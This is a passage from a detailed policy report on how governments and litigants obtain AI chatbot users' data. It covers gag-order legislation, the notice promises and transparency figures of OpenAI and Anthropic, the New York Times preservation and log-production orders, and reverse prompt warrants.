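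| What must the judge find? | Reason to believe that notice will cause a listed harm | In writing and from specific facts, that a listed harm is likely and no less restrictive alternative would avoid it | Same as House |
| Does a provider's objection pause disclosure of the data? | Not automatically | For 72 hours, unless the court changes this | Until the court rules, unless it lifts the pause earlier |
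| Who must tell the user when the order expires? | Nobody | The government, within five business days | Same as House |

Both bills would make exceptions for child exploitation cases, in which the judge could presume that notice would cause harm and issue the order without written findings.

The bills would change the outcome of some disputes over gag orders. A judge would have to review each warrant or subpoena individually, which seems to rule out the advance orders that the D.C. Circuit left possible in 2025. The judge would also have to consider whether the provider could safely notify someone within the user's organization, or the user's lawyer. Courts rejected that option in the Trump and University of Southern California cases. The bills would amend only federal law, though, and the California court also relied on a state statute.

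The pause in disclosure matters most for prior notice, and the House bill is much weaker on this point. In the Trump case, Twitter challenged the gag order on February 2, 2023, and the judge ruled on March 3. The House bill's 72-hour pause would have ended almost four weeks before the ruling. Under the Senate bill, the data would have stayed with Twitter until March unless the government had persuaded the judge to release it sooner. The drawback is that a provider could delay any warrant that comes with a gag order by filing an objection, as the trial judge in that case feared. The government could ask the court to lift the pause in urgent cases, but that would take time.

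If the House bill became law, Nora would be much better off after the gag order expired. The detective would have to contact her by at least two methods, give her a copy of the warrant, explain the nature of the inquiry with reasonable specificity, and name the court that had required secrecy. She would then have 180 days to ask for a copy of what OpenAI had disclosed. She would have these rights even if prosecutors never charged her.

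However, the government would owe her this notice only if there had been a gag order. If the detective hadn't asked for one and OpenAI had failed to write to her, the bill would not require anyone to tell her about the warrant. Senator Ron Wyden and others introduced a broader bill in 2022, the Government Surveillance Transparency Act, to ensure that people eventually learn of government demands for their data, but Congress did not pass it.

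A court could extend a gag order under the bill any number of times, even though the Office of Rep. Scott Fitzgerald's *Rep. Fitzgerald's NDO Fairness Act Passes House of Representatives* (2026) describes the bill as requiring notification after 90 days. A long investigation could therefore stay secret for years if prosecutors kept giving good reasons. The application would have to state whether the customer is a suspect and whether they already know about the investigation, but not their occupation, so a judge might still not realize that a phone number belonged to a member of Congress.

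### Are nearly all subpoenas secret?

Fitzgerald told the House that Google received more than 24,000 subpoenas for nearly 54,000 accounts in the second half of 2024, and that nearly all of these cases involved a secrecy order. He gave no source for the claim about secrecy orders.

Fitzgerald's claim is doubtful, because Google's share would have to be about three times Microsoft's 32 percent. The two companies aren't exactly comparable, since Microsoft's figure is from a later period and covers warrants and court orders as well as subpoenas. The share may also be higher among federal demands, which account for most of Microsoft's secrecy orders. But Fitzgerald didn't limit his claim to federal subpoenas, and even a share much higher than Microsoft's wouldn't be "nearly all".

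Another number in the speech looks careless. Fitzgerald said federal authorities had asked Microsoft for data from more than 5,500 accounts over the same six months, "an average of 15 requests per day". That many accounts in six months comes to about 30 a day. Fifteen would be right for a full year, or if requests covered two accounts on average.

Microsoft alone receives about ten gag orders a day, so they are a serious problem even if they don't accompany nearly every subpoena. The bill would provide better figures by requiring the attorney general to publish annual counts for each federal court district. These would cover the customers whose data the government demanded, the gag orders that courts granted and denied, and the arrests and convictions that followed.

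### Where the bill stands

The House passed the bill by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. Fitzgerald's office says the vote was unanimous, and nobody spoke against the bill in the debate. Raskin said the House had passed it twice before.

The Senate received the House bill on September 14, 2026, and sent it to the Judiciary Committee, which has also had the Coons and Lee bill since January. FastDemocracy's *NDO Fairness Act of 2025*, a page that tracks the House bill, lists no later action. If the Senate doesn't pass the House bill before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to start again in the next Congress. For now, courts can still issue gag orders with no end date.

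## What do AI companies promise about notice, and what do their reports show?

About two thirds of the American demands that Microsoft received in the second half of 2025 came without a secrecy order. In such cases the company is allowed to tell the user, and whether it does depends on its own policy. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a policy on notice and counts of the demands they receive.

### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

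OpenAI's promise of notice is fairly new. In its July 2024 policy, OpenAI (2024) wrote only that it "may give prior notice" to users whose data a government wanted, and that it "may provide delayed notice" after a gag order ended. The version that took effect on January 1, 2026 drops "may" from both clauses but keeps the same exceptions. OpenAI now "provides notice to the user before disclosing the information", and it provides delayed notice once the law allows. Users whose data OpenAI discloses without notice might therefore now be able to complain of a broken promise, which they could not do in 2024.

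Anthropic explains its promise about notice in three short paragraphs on a help page about government requests, and summarizes it in its periodic reports. The table compares those texts with OpenAI's policy on government requests and its page on civil subpoenas.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers notice? | A government demand to disclose information about a user | A government request for the user's data |
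| Does notice come before disclosure? | Yes | No timing given |
| How many days' warning does the user get? | Not stated | Not stated |
| When does the law excuse silence? | When it prohibits notice | When Anthropic believes it prohibits notice |
| What other exceptions are there? | "Exceptional circumstances", such as dangerous emergencies and hijacked accounts | "Rare exceptions", including emergencies and children at risk |
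| Does the user get notice after a gag order ends? | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Does the user hear about preservation requests? | Optional | Not mentioned |
| What about civil subpoenas? | Notice before disclosure, where "legally possible and appropriate" | Not mentioned |
| What about business accounts? | Not mentioned | Anthropic generally sends the agency to the business |

The most serious gap is that Anthropic doesn't say when it will notify users. Read literally, its promise would allow an email a month after disclosure, when the user could no longer object. Anthropic also writes that users "have a right to know when their data is requested", which suggests prompt notice but may mean only that users have a right to know about the request. OpenAI promises to write to users before disclosure but doesn't say how long before. Unlike Automattic, neither company promises to send the user a copy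 of the demand or to hold the data while the user goes to court.

Anthropic's wording is better for users whose data it refuses to hand over, because it promises notice whenever someone requests the data, even if nothing is disclosed. OpenAI promises to write to users "before disclosing", so it is unclear whether they hear about the many demands that lead to no disclosure. If OpenAI rejected a badly drafted subpoena for the payment details of Nora, the imaginary ChatGPT user, she would still want to know, because the detective could send a better one or try her bank.

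Neither company gives a complete list of exceptions. OpenAI introduces its examples with "such as" and Anthropic with "including". OpenAI also makes an exception for notice "prohibited by law" without explaining which country's law counts. Its American company sometimes answers foreign governments directly, if the demand is valid in the requesting country and consistent with American law and international human rights norms. A government that forbids notice by statute, as the United Kingdom does for communications data, could argue that OpenAI's own policy requires it not to tell the user.

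OpenAI's promise of delayed notice has a gap too. It applies when the law *no longer* prohibits notice, and the example given is an expired gag order. If OpenAI chose not to notify a user because of an emergency, no law had prohibited notice, so the clause doesn't clearly require OpenAI to notify them later. Someone whose chats it disclosed in an emergency that turned out to be a misunderstanding might never find out.

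Google, Microsoft and Meta had notice policies before they had the chatbots Gemini, Copilot and Meta's AI assistant. The policies cover user data in general, so their promises of prior notice should extend to chat logs. Microsoft, for instance, applies the same principles to all government requests for customer data. OpenAI and Meta both make an exception when notice would be "counterproductive", but OpenAI gives the example of a compromised account, which makes its exception look narrower.

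### Civil subpoenas

OpenAI's April 2026 page on civil subpoenas makes a weaker commitment to notice than its policy on government requests. The company says it will notify users where this is "appropriate", but gives no examples of when it would not be. The page also doesn't commit OpenAI to notifying users after disclosure, even if they had no advance warning.

The page does describe some obstacles for litigants. OpenAI accepts demands only from the state court in Santa Clara County or the federal court for Northern California, or out-of-state demands that a California court has adopted. It doesn't accept service by email. It also warns that it may be unable to find an account from a name, phone number or IP address alone, which gives some protection to people who use ChatGPT under a pseudonym.

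OpenAI may also object if a litigant wants an opponent's data and hasn't first tried to get it from the opponent. This may protect users better than the promise of notice, because an opponent who is asked first hears of the request directly. But the rule covers only the litigant's opponent, so it wouldn't help Nora if the fire alarm company in the warehouse case subpoenaed OpenAI for her account details.

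Anthropic's help page covers only government demands, and its reports don't mention civil ones. So a Claude user involved in a divorce or an employment dispute can't tell from either what Anthropic would do if the other side demanded their logs.

### Business accounts

When an agency wants data about a business that uses Claude, Anthropic generally asks the agency to go to the business first. This helps the business, which can then object.

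The employee who typed the prompts may be worse off. Suppose Nora used Claude through her employer's account. The detective would take his demand to the employer, and Anthropic would have no data to disclose and perhaps nobody to notify. Whether Nora heard about it would depend on her employer, which might be glad to help the police and could have its own reasons to suspect her. The same applies to people who use another company's app that runs on Claude, because Anthropic's customer is that company.

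The opposite problem arises when employees use personal accounts for work. *When AI Companies Decide What Law Enforcement Gets* (2026), an article by the consulting firm Tech Jacks Solutions, notes that the privacy policy Anthropic introduced in July 2026 covers the Free, Pro and Max plans but not business plans. An employee who pastes a client's file into a Pro account is the user, so any notice would go to the employee, not to the employer or the client. The article adds that Claude can now carry out long tasks across other services, so its logs may contain information about people who have never used it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to notify people who appear in someone else's log.

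### Could a user enforce the promise?

Suppose a detective subpoenaed Nora's payment details without a gag order, and OpenAI disclosed them without notifying her. She would first have to find out, which would be hard because OpenAI is the most likely source of that information.

Nora would then need a legal basis for a claim. OpenAI says at the start of its government policy that the document is "solely intended for use by law enforcement" and other officials. Its civil page is for lawyers and litigants and is labeled informational. Anthropic addresses its promise to users, but on a help page that is not part of the terms they accept. Nora could argue that she relied on a published promise and that it formed part of her contract. OpenAI would reply that it wrote its policy for the police, and American courts have disagreed about whether privacy policies are contracts.

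She would also have to show how the lack of notice harmed her. Homeland Security has repeatedly withdrawn administrative subpoenas after users went to court, so a user who lost the chance to challenge one could plausibly argue that notice would have changed the outcome. That argument is much weaker for a warrant. The Stored Communications Act, if it covers ChatGPT, also rules out a lawsuit over the disclosure itself, so she would have to base her claim on the missing notice alone.

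Regulators have a better chance because they don't need a user who can prove a loss. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can act against companies for deceptive statements about privacy, and state attorneys general have similar powers. But regulators would also need evidence that a company had broken its promise, and the companies' reports don't provide any.

### Reports that companies make on their own initiative

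OpenAI and Anthropic promise to notify users when a government asks for their data. The promise doesn't apply when the company goes to the police without being asked.

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software scans conversations for signs of violence and other banned uses. Trained staff review the flagged conversations, the messages around them and the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the matter, ban the account, or refer a serious case for a deeper investigation, which assesses the risk against structured criteria. When the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

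OpenAI has made these criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, because someone who leaves one out may still be dangerous. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O’Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that the company had not reported the shooter's account in 2025 because it saw no credible and imminent planning. She wrote that the company would report the account under the new criteria.

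The case for a lower threshold is easy to understand after a shooting like that, but it would also mean reporting more people who would never have hurt anyone. Because they would face no trial, they might never learn that they had been reported.

OpenAI doesn't promise to tell users that it has reported them. It does tell them when it takes action against their accounts, and they can appeal a ban. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an email, text message or push notification if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. Since July 2026, they have also received an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). Users can't infer from a ban that OpenAI has reported them to the police, because most bans don't involve the police.

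OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. At that pace, it would make over 400 in six months, nearly three times the 146 legal demands for the content of chats that governments made in the first half of the year. The comparison is rough, because the periods differ and a referral may contain less than a full log. Still, OpenAI may now contact the police about its users' conversations more often than the police contact it with warrants.

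Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI didn't say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to particular people, how many led to arrests, or whether the number had risen. OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and linked to two news reports as support.

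One of them concerns a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Prosecutors accuse him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. They must have detained him around June 20, so OpenAI made this referral before the quarter it was describing.

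The farmer denies guilt. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission is important, because a message can read very differently once one knows which question it answered. A defendant who knows that the company holds the other half of the conversation can ask for it. The farmer found out that investigators had his messages because he was arrested. Someone the police investigated in secret would not know there was anything to ask for.

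Police who receive a referral from OpenAI can get a warrant for the rest of the user's chats. OpenAI's promise of notice would apply to that warrant unless a court ordered the company not to tell the user. Nora might then learn about the warrant from OpenAI without learning that the company's own referral had prompted it.

More information may come in 2027. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting with the second half of 2026, and committed in O'Leary's letter to working with Canada on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". But as Rijo notes, OpenAI hasn't promised to publish referral counts by country or the number of chats it ends automatically. It has promised anonymized examples and "relevant data", and it will decide which data are relevant.

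Anthropic seems to have given itself a similar freedom. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy allows it to share consumers' conversations with law enforcement on a "good faith belief" that disclosure is warranted, without a subpoena or warrant. The article relies on other reviews of the policy and warns that the exact trigger needs checking against the full text, so the clause's scope is uncertain. Many technology companies have similar clauses. Anthropic's clause is compatible with its help page, which promises not to disclose data in response to government requests without valid legal process, except in emergencies. The help page doesn't cover disclosures that no government requested.

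When providers find child sexual abuse material, American law requires them to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests for user data that it received. Several reports can concern one user, so the number of users reported is smaller. A report may identify the user and include the material, and OpenAI says NCMEC reviews the reports and sends them to the police.

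Anthropic's numbers are lower but rising fast. It reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half. In the first half of 2026 it submitted 15,079 reports, a slightly different unit from pieces of content. Of these, 12,614 came from software that compares uploads with known illegal images, and 2,018 came from a program that looks for new images. Matching known images is presumably more reliable, so an innocent user is more likely to be among the 2,018. Neither company promises to tell the people it reports. Few would argue for warning someone before the police act on such a report, but if a program mistakes a parent's medical photo for abuse, the parent has a strong interest in hearing about it afterwards.

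### How many demands the companies receive

Government requests to OpenAI for content rose from 8 in the first half of 2024 to 146 in the first half of 2026, and requests for non-content data rose from 29 to 620. The table gives OpenAI's figures for four half-years and omits the first half of 2025. OpenAI's summary page for 2026 shows only the requests received.

| Period | Non-content requests | Of which OpenAI disclosed data | Content requests | Of which OpenAI disclosed data | Emergency requests | Of which OpenAI disclosed data |
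|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 29 | 18 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| July to December 2024 | 57 | 43 | 13 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| July to December 2025 | 224 | 146 | 75 | 62 | 10 | 1 |
| January to June 2026 | 620 | Not shown | 146 | Not shown | 28 | Not shown |

Part of the rise presumably comes from more people using ChatGPT, and part from investigators learning that chat logs exist and are worth requesting, but the figures don't show how much each contributed. OpenAI's numbers are still small by the standards of older companies. In the second half of 2025 it received 309 requests of all kinds from governments around the world. Microsoft received roughly 5,700 from American authorities alone, judging by its count of secrecy orders and their share of the total. If chat logs become as routine a source of evidence as email, OpenAI's numbers will probably rise much further.

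In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83 percent of government requests for content and 65 percent of requests for non-content data. Content is more sensitive, but requests for it usually come with a warrant, which a judge has already reviewed, unlike a subpoena. OpenAI doesn't explain in its reports why it disclosed nothing in the other cases. It may have rejected the demand or had no data on the person, and an agency may have withdrawn some requests. Only a rejection would show that the company protected the user.

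Emergency requests had the lowest rate, which is reassuring because only the provider checks them. The next disclosure count is worth checking because there were 28 requests in the first half of 2026.

A single request can cover more than one account. OpenAI reports that its 62 content disclosures in the second half of 2025 covered 84 accounts, and its 146 non-content disclosures covered 307. In the second half of 2024, it disclosed content from 17 accounts.

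Anthropic receives far fewer requests. It received one non-content request in the second half of 2024, for which it provided no data, and no requests of any kind in the first half of 2025. In the second half of 2025, it received 2 content requests covering 8 accounts and provided data for both. It also received 20 non-content requests covering 55 accounts and provided data for 7. These numbers are too small for percentages to mean much.

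Anthropic's totals are hard to compare with OpenAI's because Anthropic sends agencies to its business customers. Its report does not include demands made to those businesses, although the police may still read conversations with Claude. Anthropic is also slower to publish. When it updated its transparency page on July 23, 2026, the page had child safety figures for the first half of the year, but its latest report on government requests covered the second half of 2025.

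The companies are allowed to publish only ranges for the number of national security demands they receive. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025. Anthropic uses a narrower range of 0 to 99, but it reports a full year at a time, a year late, so its latest figure is for 2024. These ranges don't show whether either company received any demands.

### What the reports leave out

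The reports don't show whether the companies keep their promises of notice, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the number of users it notified, before or after disclosure. OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts in the second half of 2025, but the public can't tell how many of those users, if any, it notified.

Some other providers publish figures that would help. The table compares their reports with OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on government requests.

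| Figure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Another provider that publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation requests | No | Yes, for the second half of 2025 | |
| Secrecy orders | No | No | Microsoft |
| Demands from private parties | No | No | Apple, for the United States |
| Subpoenas, warrants and court orders counted separately | No | No | Automattic, for Tumblr |
| Requests by country | No | No | Automattic |
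| Time taken to respond | No | No | Automattic |
| Homeland Security subpoenas | No | No | Reddit |

The count of secrecy orders is the most useful of these, because secrecy orders are the main reason users don't get notice. If courts attached them to OpenAI's demands as often as to Microsoft's American ones, about 245 of OpenAI's 766 content and non-content requests in the first half of 2026 would have come with one. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI's figures include foreign demands, and a warrant for chats in a secret investigation may be more likely to come with a secrecy order than a subpoena for an email address is. OpenAI knows the real number, and Microsoft has shown that a company can publish its count without revealing any investigation.

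Separate counts for each type of demand would also help readers assess notice. Users have had the most success fighting administrative subpoenas, so a missing notice email does the most harm in those cases. Automattic received 119 demands for Tumblr users' data in the first half of 2024, of which 41 percent were subpoenas, 44 percent search warrants and 13 percent emergency requests. OpenAI's count of 620 non-content requests combines administrative subpoenas, grand jury subpoenas and court orders, so readers can't tell how many were administrative subpoenas.

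Response times would show how much warning a user could have had. Automattic reports the median time to its first reply and to its substantive response, which takes much longer because the company often goes back and forth with the government. A company that discloses data the same day can't give meaningful prior notice, even if its policy promises it.

Apple reports demands from private parties in the United States as well as from governments. OpenAI and Anthropic don't report private demands, so readers can't tell how many subpoenas litigants send them each year. OpenAI wrote a separate page of instructions for these litigants in April 2026, which suggests that it receives more than a few.

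Each half-year, a company could easily report how many affected users it notified before disclosure, how many it notified afterwards, and how many it has not notified, with the reason in each case, such as a gag order, an emergency, a hijacked account or another exception. It could give the same figures for its own reports to the police. A gag order forbids a company to reveal a particular demand, which half-yearly totals would rarely do. The exception is perhaps a company that receives as few demands as Anthropic, which could give ranges instead.

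## Who should be told when a demand covers millions of users or names none?

OpenAI and Anthropic can keep their promises to notify users only if they know which user a demand concerns. In a copyright lawsuit, a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted and later to hand over millions of ChatGPT logs. In Maine, Homeland Security gave OpenAI text from a conversation and asked whose it was.

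### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied its articles to train ChatGPT and that ChatGPT reproduced them for users. Other publishers brought similar claims, and one federal court in Manhattan now handles the cases together. The publishers wanted the chat logs because ChatGPT's replies might contain their articles.

In January 2025 they complained to Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles the disputes over evidence, that OpenAI was deleting logs. She refused to make it keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. On May 13, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) noted that OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so voluntarily. She ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted",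 even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that it already kept tens of billions of conversations and that the deleted ones would add little. In her May 16 reply, she returned to an example from January, in which a user who had found a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT might hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence. The deleted chats would then be more likely than the others to contain such evidence. District Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, upheld the order on June 26. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The inference is plausible, but it concerns a small group, and the order also preserved everyone else's deleted chats.

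### Twenty-three days

OpenAI told the public about the order on June 5, 23 days after Wang issued it. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the order affected users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and developers who had no agreement with OpenAI to store nothing. It covered temporary chats, which users expected to disappear. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu plans.

OpenAI could have told users earlier, since it was under no gag order and Wang's order was public. It isn't clear why the company waited, though it made the announcement two days after filing a formal objection with Stein. An earlier announcement wouldn't have risked the destruction of evidence, the usual reason for silence, because the order prevented deletion.

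The order also applied to conversations that people hadn't had yet, which made the delay worse. Someone who opened a temporary chat on May 20 to ask about a medical symptom couldn't have stopped the order, but with notice could have decided not to ask. OpenAI's policy on government requests did not cover this order, and its later page on civil subpoenas would not clearly cover it either, because OpenAI was itself the defendant.

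### Two users who tried to object

Two ChatGPT users asked to join the lawsuit. Wang rejected the first request in May, before OpenAI's announcement. According to an Ars Technica report quoted by Slashdot, the user had filed on behalf of his company, and a company needs a lawyer to file.

The second user, Aidan Hunt, sometimes gave ChatGPT sensitive personal and commercial information. He argued that the order had created a "nationwide mass surveillance program" and that users had received no warning, according to *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users*. Wang turned him down too and rejected that description. It was exaggerated, since the order made a private company keep data for one lawsuit and gave none of it to the government, but Hunt's complaint about the lack of warning was sound.

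A user would find it hard to join the lawsuit to protect their own privacy. Federal rules give an outsider a right to join only if the existing parties don't adequately represent the outsider's interest. OpenAI was already making the privacy argument, so a judge could easily conclude that it adequately represented users.

### What OpenAI still keeps

In October 2025, the publishers and OpenAI agreed to end OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats, effective September 26. Under the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI still holds the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI may therefore still have a chat that an American deleted in July 2025. Police with a warrant could presumably ask for it, even though OpenAI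 kept it only because of a copyright dispute.

OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to 89 website domains that the publishers had listed, wherever the users are. The list includes the domains of the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald and the social network Parler. OpenAI had already searched for these accounts, so it could have written to each account's owner, but the agreement doesn't require it to.

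### Twenty million conversations, then 88 million more

The publishers also wanted to read logs. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* reports that they first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, in May 2025. They later asked for a sample of 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024, according to a motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026). OpenAI offered 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step. OpenAI then proposed instead to hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026).

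Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations in de-identified form, without the details that show who wrote them. Brodkin (2025) reported in *OpenAI slams court order* that these are whole conversations rather than single questions and answers. In its November objection, OpenAI (2025) wrote that more than 99.99 percent of them had nothing to do with the publishers' claims, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant. Wang answered that a chat without any copied article could still bear on fair use, the rule that permits some copying without a license. OpenAI relies on that rule, and ordinary conversations show what people use ChatGPT for.

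Stein upheld Wang's decision on January 5, 2026. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards that satisfied Wang: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order restricted how the parties could use it. Stein found that Wang didn't have to choose the method least intrusive for users. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited a case about secretly recorded phone calls, but Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy because they had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily.

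In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that these conversations date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. OpenAI's page on the lawsuit, updated through October 2026, discusses the 20 million logs but doesn't mention the 88 million. OpenAI may have told users elsewhere, but someone who relied on that page would not learn about an order more than four times as large.

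On July 9, 2026, the Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organizations asked the court to penalize OpenAI, alleging that it went on deleting chats after the May 2025 order and had to replace more than a million of the conversations chosen for the sample as a result. If that is true, OpenAI's June announcement was partly wrong, because some of the chats it said it was keeping were gone, and users would have had no way to tell which. The larger question of fair use was still undecided in early November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

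### Who spoke for the users

In its June 2025 objection, OpenAI (2025) invoked the privacy rights of its "hundreds of millions of users around the world". It had the money to fight, and it cut the first sample to one-seventieth of the number of conversations the publishers first demanded.

But OpenAI also had reasons to keep the logs from the publishers, since they might show that ChatGPT copied articles. Wang noticed this, and wrote that OpenAI had either changed its mind after de-identifying 20 million logs or had never meant to produce them, and that neither possibility reflected well on it. OpenAI delivered the logs in December 2025 after using an AI tool to make 19 billion redactions. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. Some of the redactions may have protected people, but by then the judge had little reason to trust OpenAI's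 account of what privacy required.

OpenAI had also created the problem by storing so much data. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argued in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that cared about privacy wouldn't collect all of it. Users of other chatbots may not have a company defending their privacy, even out of self-interest. Anthropic was willing to produce five million of its users' conversations in another lawsuit, and according to OpenAI, both Wang and the Times cited this against OpenAI.

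### What de-identification protects

De-identification removes or masks names, email addresses and similar details. It works well against a casual reader or a search for a particular person by name, but less well when the story identifies the person. If one of the logs came from Nora, the imaginary ChatGPT user, and described a fire at her workplace, a quarrel with the owner and an insurance claim, a reader from her town could identify her without her name.

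In its December 2025 objection, OpenAI (2025) cited *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010), an article on this problem by Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm. The article recounts how AOL published about 20 million search queries in 2006 after replacing its users' names with numbers. Two New York Times reporters soon worked out that one number belonged to Thelma Arnold, a widow in Georgia. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* makes the same objection to Wang's order and calls both the anonymization and the protective order "nonsense".

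That goes too far. AOL published its data to the whole world and grouped the queries by user, so reporters could combine many small clues. The publishers' lawyers get mostly unconnected conversations, and OpenAI says its access controls are designed to stop them from copying or printing irrelevant ones. The court's order also bars a lawyer who recognizes someone from using the information for another purpose. The remaining risk comes from leaks and from single conversations that identify their author. More redaction would reduce that risk, but the 19 billion redactions show that it can also make the evidence worthless.

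### Notice of a bulk order

The preservation order and the production order call for different kinds of notice.

A public announcement suits a preservation order because nearly everyone affected can tell that it applies to them. It takes little effort, and OpenAI could have made one on the first day. But many people don't read company blogs, and the company chooses the wording. In its announcement, OpenAI called the lawsuit "baseless" and blamed the Times.

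A message to each affected user would reach more people than a blog post and seems clearly better. For the preservation order, OpenAI could have sent everyone the same text, or displayed a line in the temporary chat window saying that a court had required it to keep these conversations. The line in the chat window would have warned people as they were deciding what to type.

Individual messages work less well for the 20 million logs. OpenAI would have had to keep each log linked to its account, and de-identification is meant to cut that link. It was also hard for users to judge their odds of being in the sample. If OpenAI drew the sample at random and it was 0.5 percent of the logs, the National Law Review's figure, someone with about 140 conversations in the pool had an even chance that at least one was included. With "tens of billions" of logs in the pool, the chance would be smaller. And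 if users could withdraw their chats, those who had read Times articles for free would be among the first to opt out, which would bias the sample.

A court-appointed representative could have helped most with production. An independent lawyer or privacy expert could have read part of the sample under the protective order, tested whether anyone could identify the users, and told Wang which redactions mattered. She ordered OpenAI and the publishers to agree on a way to de-identify the 88 million further logs and "protect any users' privacy", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), but users' privacy is neither side's main interest. The role could be modelled on the independent ombudsman who advises American bankruptcy courts when a company wants to sell customers' personal data in a way its privacy policy doesn't allow. A representative would add cost and delay, though probably not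 much in a case that has already produced at least 14 motions over evidence. One person also can't represent the different wishes of hundreds of millions of people, some of whom may want the publishers to win.

A bulk order identifies so few users that notifying only them would reach almost nobody. Notifying them still makes sense as an additional step. OpenAI could write to the accounts linked to the 89 domains, and to any user whose conversation a party wants to quote in open court, if it can still trace that user.

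### The Maine warrant

The first known federal warrant to OpenAI for user data became public in October 2025, when *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) described court papers newly unsealed in Maine. Homeland Security Investigations agents had spent about a year trying to identify the administrator of dark web sites that distributed child sexual abuse material.

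The investigators knew the administrator they suspected only by an alias. While chatting with an undercover agent, he mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies. The prompts had no apparent connection to the crimes. In one, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek, according to Cybersecurity News' *DHS Asks OpenAI To Share Information on ChatGPT Prompts Used By Users*.

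The agents asked OpenAI for the account behind the text, including the user's name, address, payment data and other conversations. Pfefferkorn writes in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that OpenAI apparently complied by providing a spreadsheet, and that the government has since arrested a suspect. The spreadsheet's contents are not public, so it is unknown how much it helped.

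Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited. It sought only the account that had entered a specific prompt and received two long, specific replies, so it was very unlikely to match an innocent user. The agents also had good evidence that the person who wrote the prompts ran the sites. The one user concerned, or at least his lawyer, learned from the arrest that investigators had been looking for him.

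### How a search across all users would work

A reverse prompt warrant without such distinctive text would be different. Suppose the Ohio detective has no suspect in the warehouse fire and asks OpenAI for every account used in February to ask how quickly a warehouse burns down.

OpenAI would have to search the stored conversations of all its users, because it wouldn't know which conversations matched. An exact search would miss people who phrased the question differently, and a search loose enough to find them would also return more people who meant something else. OpenAI would then look up the accounts behind the matching conversations and give the detective the list.

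OpenAI hasn't said publicly how well it can do this. In May 2025 an OpenAI witness told the court in the copyright case that it had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content. The publishers say other evidence has shown this to be false, and that OpenAI keeps logs in searchable form for 30 days before deleting or compressing them. The Maine warrant shows that OpenAI could find at least one account from a piece of text, and Pfefferkorn infers in her Harvard lecture that it could also return a list of several accounts.

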